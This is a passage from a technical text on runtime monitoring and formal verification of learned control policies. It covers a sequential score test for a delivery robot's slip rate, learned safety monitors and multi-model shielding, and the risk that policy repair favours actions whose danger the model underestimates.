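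A simple version of such a monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. To test whether the slip probability is still at most 0.16, it multiplies the score by 0.3/0.16 = 1.875 after each slip and by 0.7/0.84 = 0.833 after each safe pass. The average multiplier is 0.16·1.875 + 0.84·0.833 = 1 at a slip probability of exactly 0.16 and below 1 at lower probabilities. If the slip probability is still at most 0.16, the score therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a score of 20 is strong evidence that the floor has changed.

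If the slip probability rises to 0.3, the score takes about 50 deliveries to reach 20. The robot will have fallen seven or eight times by then, compared with about four times in as many deliveries at the highest permitted rate. The monitor limits how long an outdated guarantee stays in use, but it does not prevent the first falls.

The monitor can react faster if it tests the model's exact value. With 0.05 in place of 0.16 and 0.2 in place of 0.3, the same increase triggers an alarm after about ten deliveries. However, this monitor would eventually also raise an alarm at a slip probability of 0.12, where the robot's risk of 0.06 is still within its bound.

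Some events deserve more weight than others. *Alignment Monitoring* gives the example of a system leaving a group of states that is impossible to leave in the model. The safety proof may depend on the system staying in that group, so observing a single exit can invalidate the proof.

Another kind of monitor estimates the danger in the current run instead of testing the model. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a way to learn such monitors from data and reports that they are more accurate and cautious than the alternatives, especially those that use no model. Such a monitor could trigger a safe stop before harm occurs, which a test of the slip rate cannot do.

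*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a system that starts with several candidate models instead of one and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the system discards that model, so it becomes less restrictive as it learns. One version prefers actions that will rule models out.

The safety proof requires the candidates to include an accurate model from the start, and observations to clearly contradict the wrong models. The delivery robot could slip once whether its slip probability is 0.05 or 0.3, so a probabilistic version would have to accumulate evidence, as the score does.

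### Whether a small hand-made model is enough

A rough model may be enough to find a bug. The bridge policy chooses less protective maintenance because of the year it receives as input. Different deterioration rates would change how many failures this causes, but the network would still react to the year. A spurious counterexample from a rough model does little harm, because the engineer can test it before changing anything.

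Repair is harder to justify on the same model, because the search for a safer policy favours actions whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a state has ten alternative actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the engineer has tried each one 20 times. The chance that at least one action shows no failures is 73%. A program that picks the lowest computed risk would choose that action and report a risk of 0, although its true risk is above the bound of 0.08. The bridge model has up to 62 alternatives in each state, and with that many, such a mistake would be almost certain under the same assumptions.

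Choosing between alternatives by the upper end of each interval reduces this danger, since an alternative with no failures in 20 trials still has an upper limit of 0.168. The engineer also has to adjust the confidence level for the number of alternatives.

A learned model can lead to a bad repair in the same way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe and fast, but the training data did not include the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has collected more data. The proposal is part of a research agenda and has not been tested, but the rule is easy to apply to a small hand-made model. An engineer can list every transition that the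 repaired policy uses and the old one did not, and test those first.

The sepsis policy is especially exposed to this kind of error. It reaches the highest survival probability possible in the model, 0.8751, so it benefits from every treatment effect that the data exaggerates by chance. Gross contrasts the exact probabilities from model checking with earlier statistical estimates from patient records, which have a margin of error. Although model checking calculates exactly, its inputs also come from patient records.

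The most direct way to check a repair is to test the repaired policy in a new trial. If the delivery robot fell at most eight times in 200 new deliveries, the upper limit on its risk of falling would be 0.077 or lower, which is below the bound regardless of what the model left out. A robot with a true risk of 0.025 would pass this test about 93% of the time and fall about five times on average. Those falls may be acceptable for a robot, but doctors could not test a sepsis policy this way because each failure would be a patient's death.
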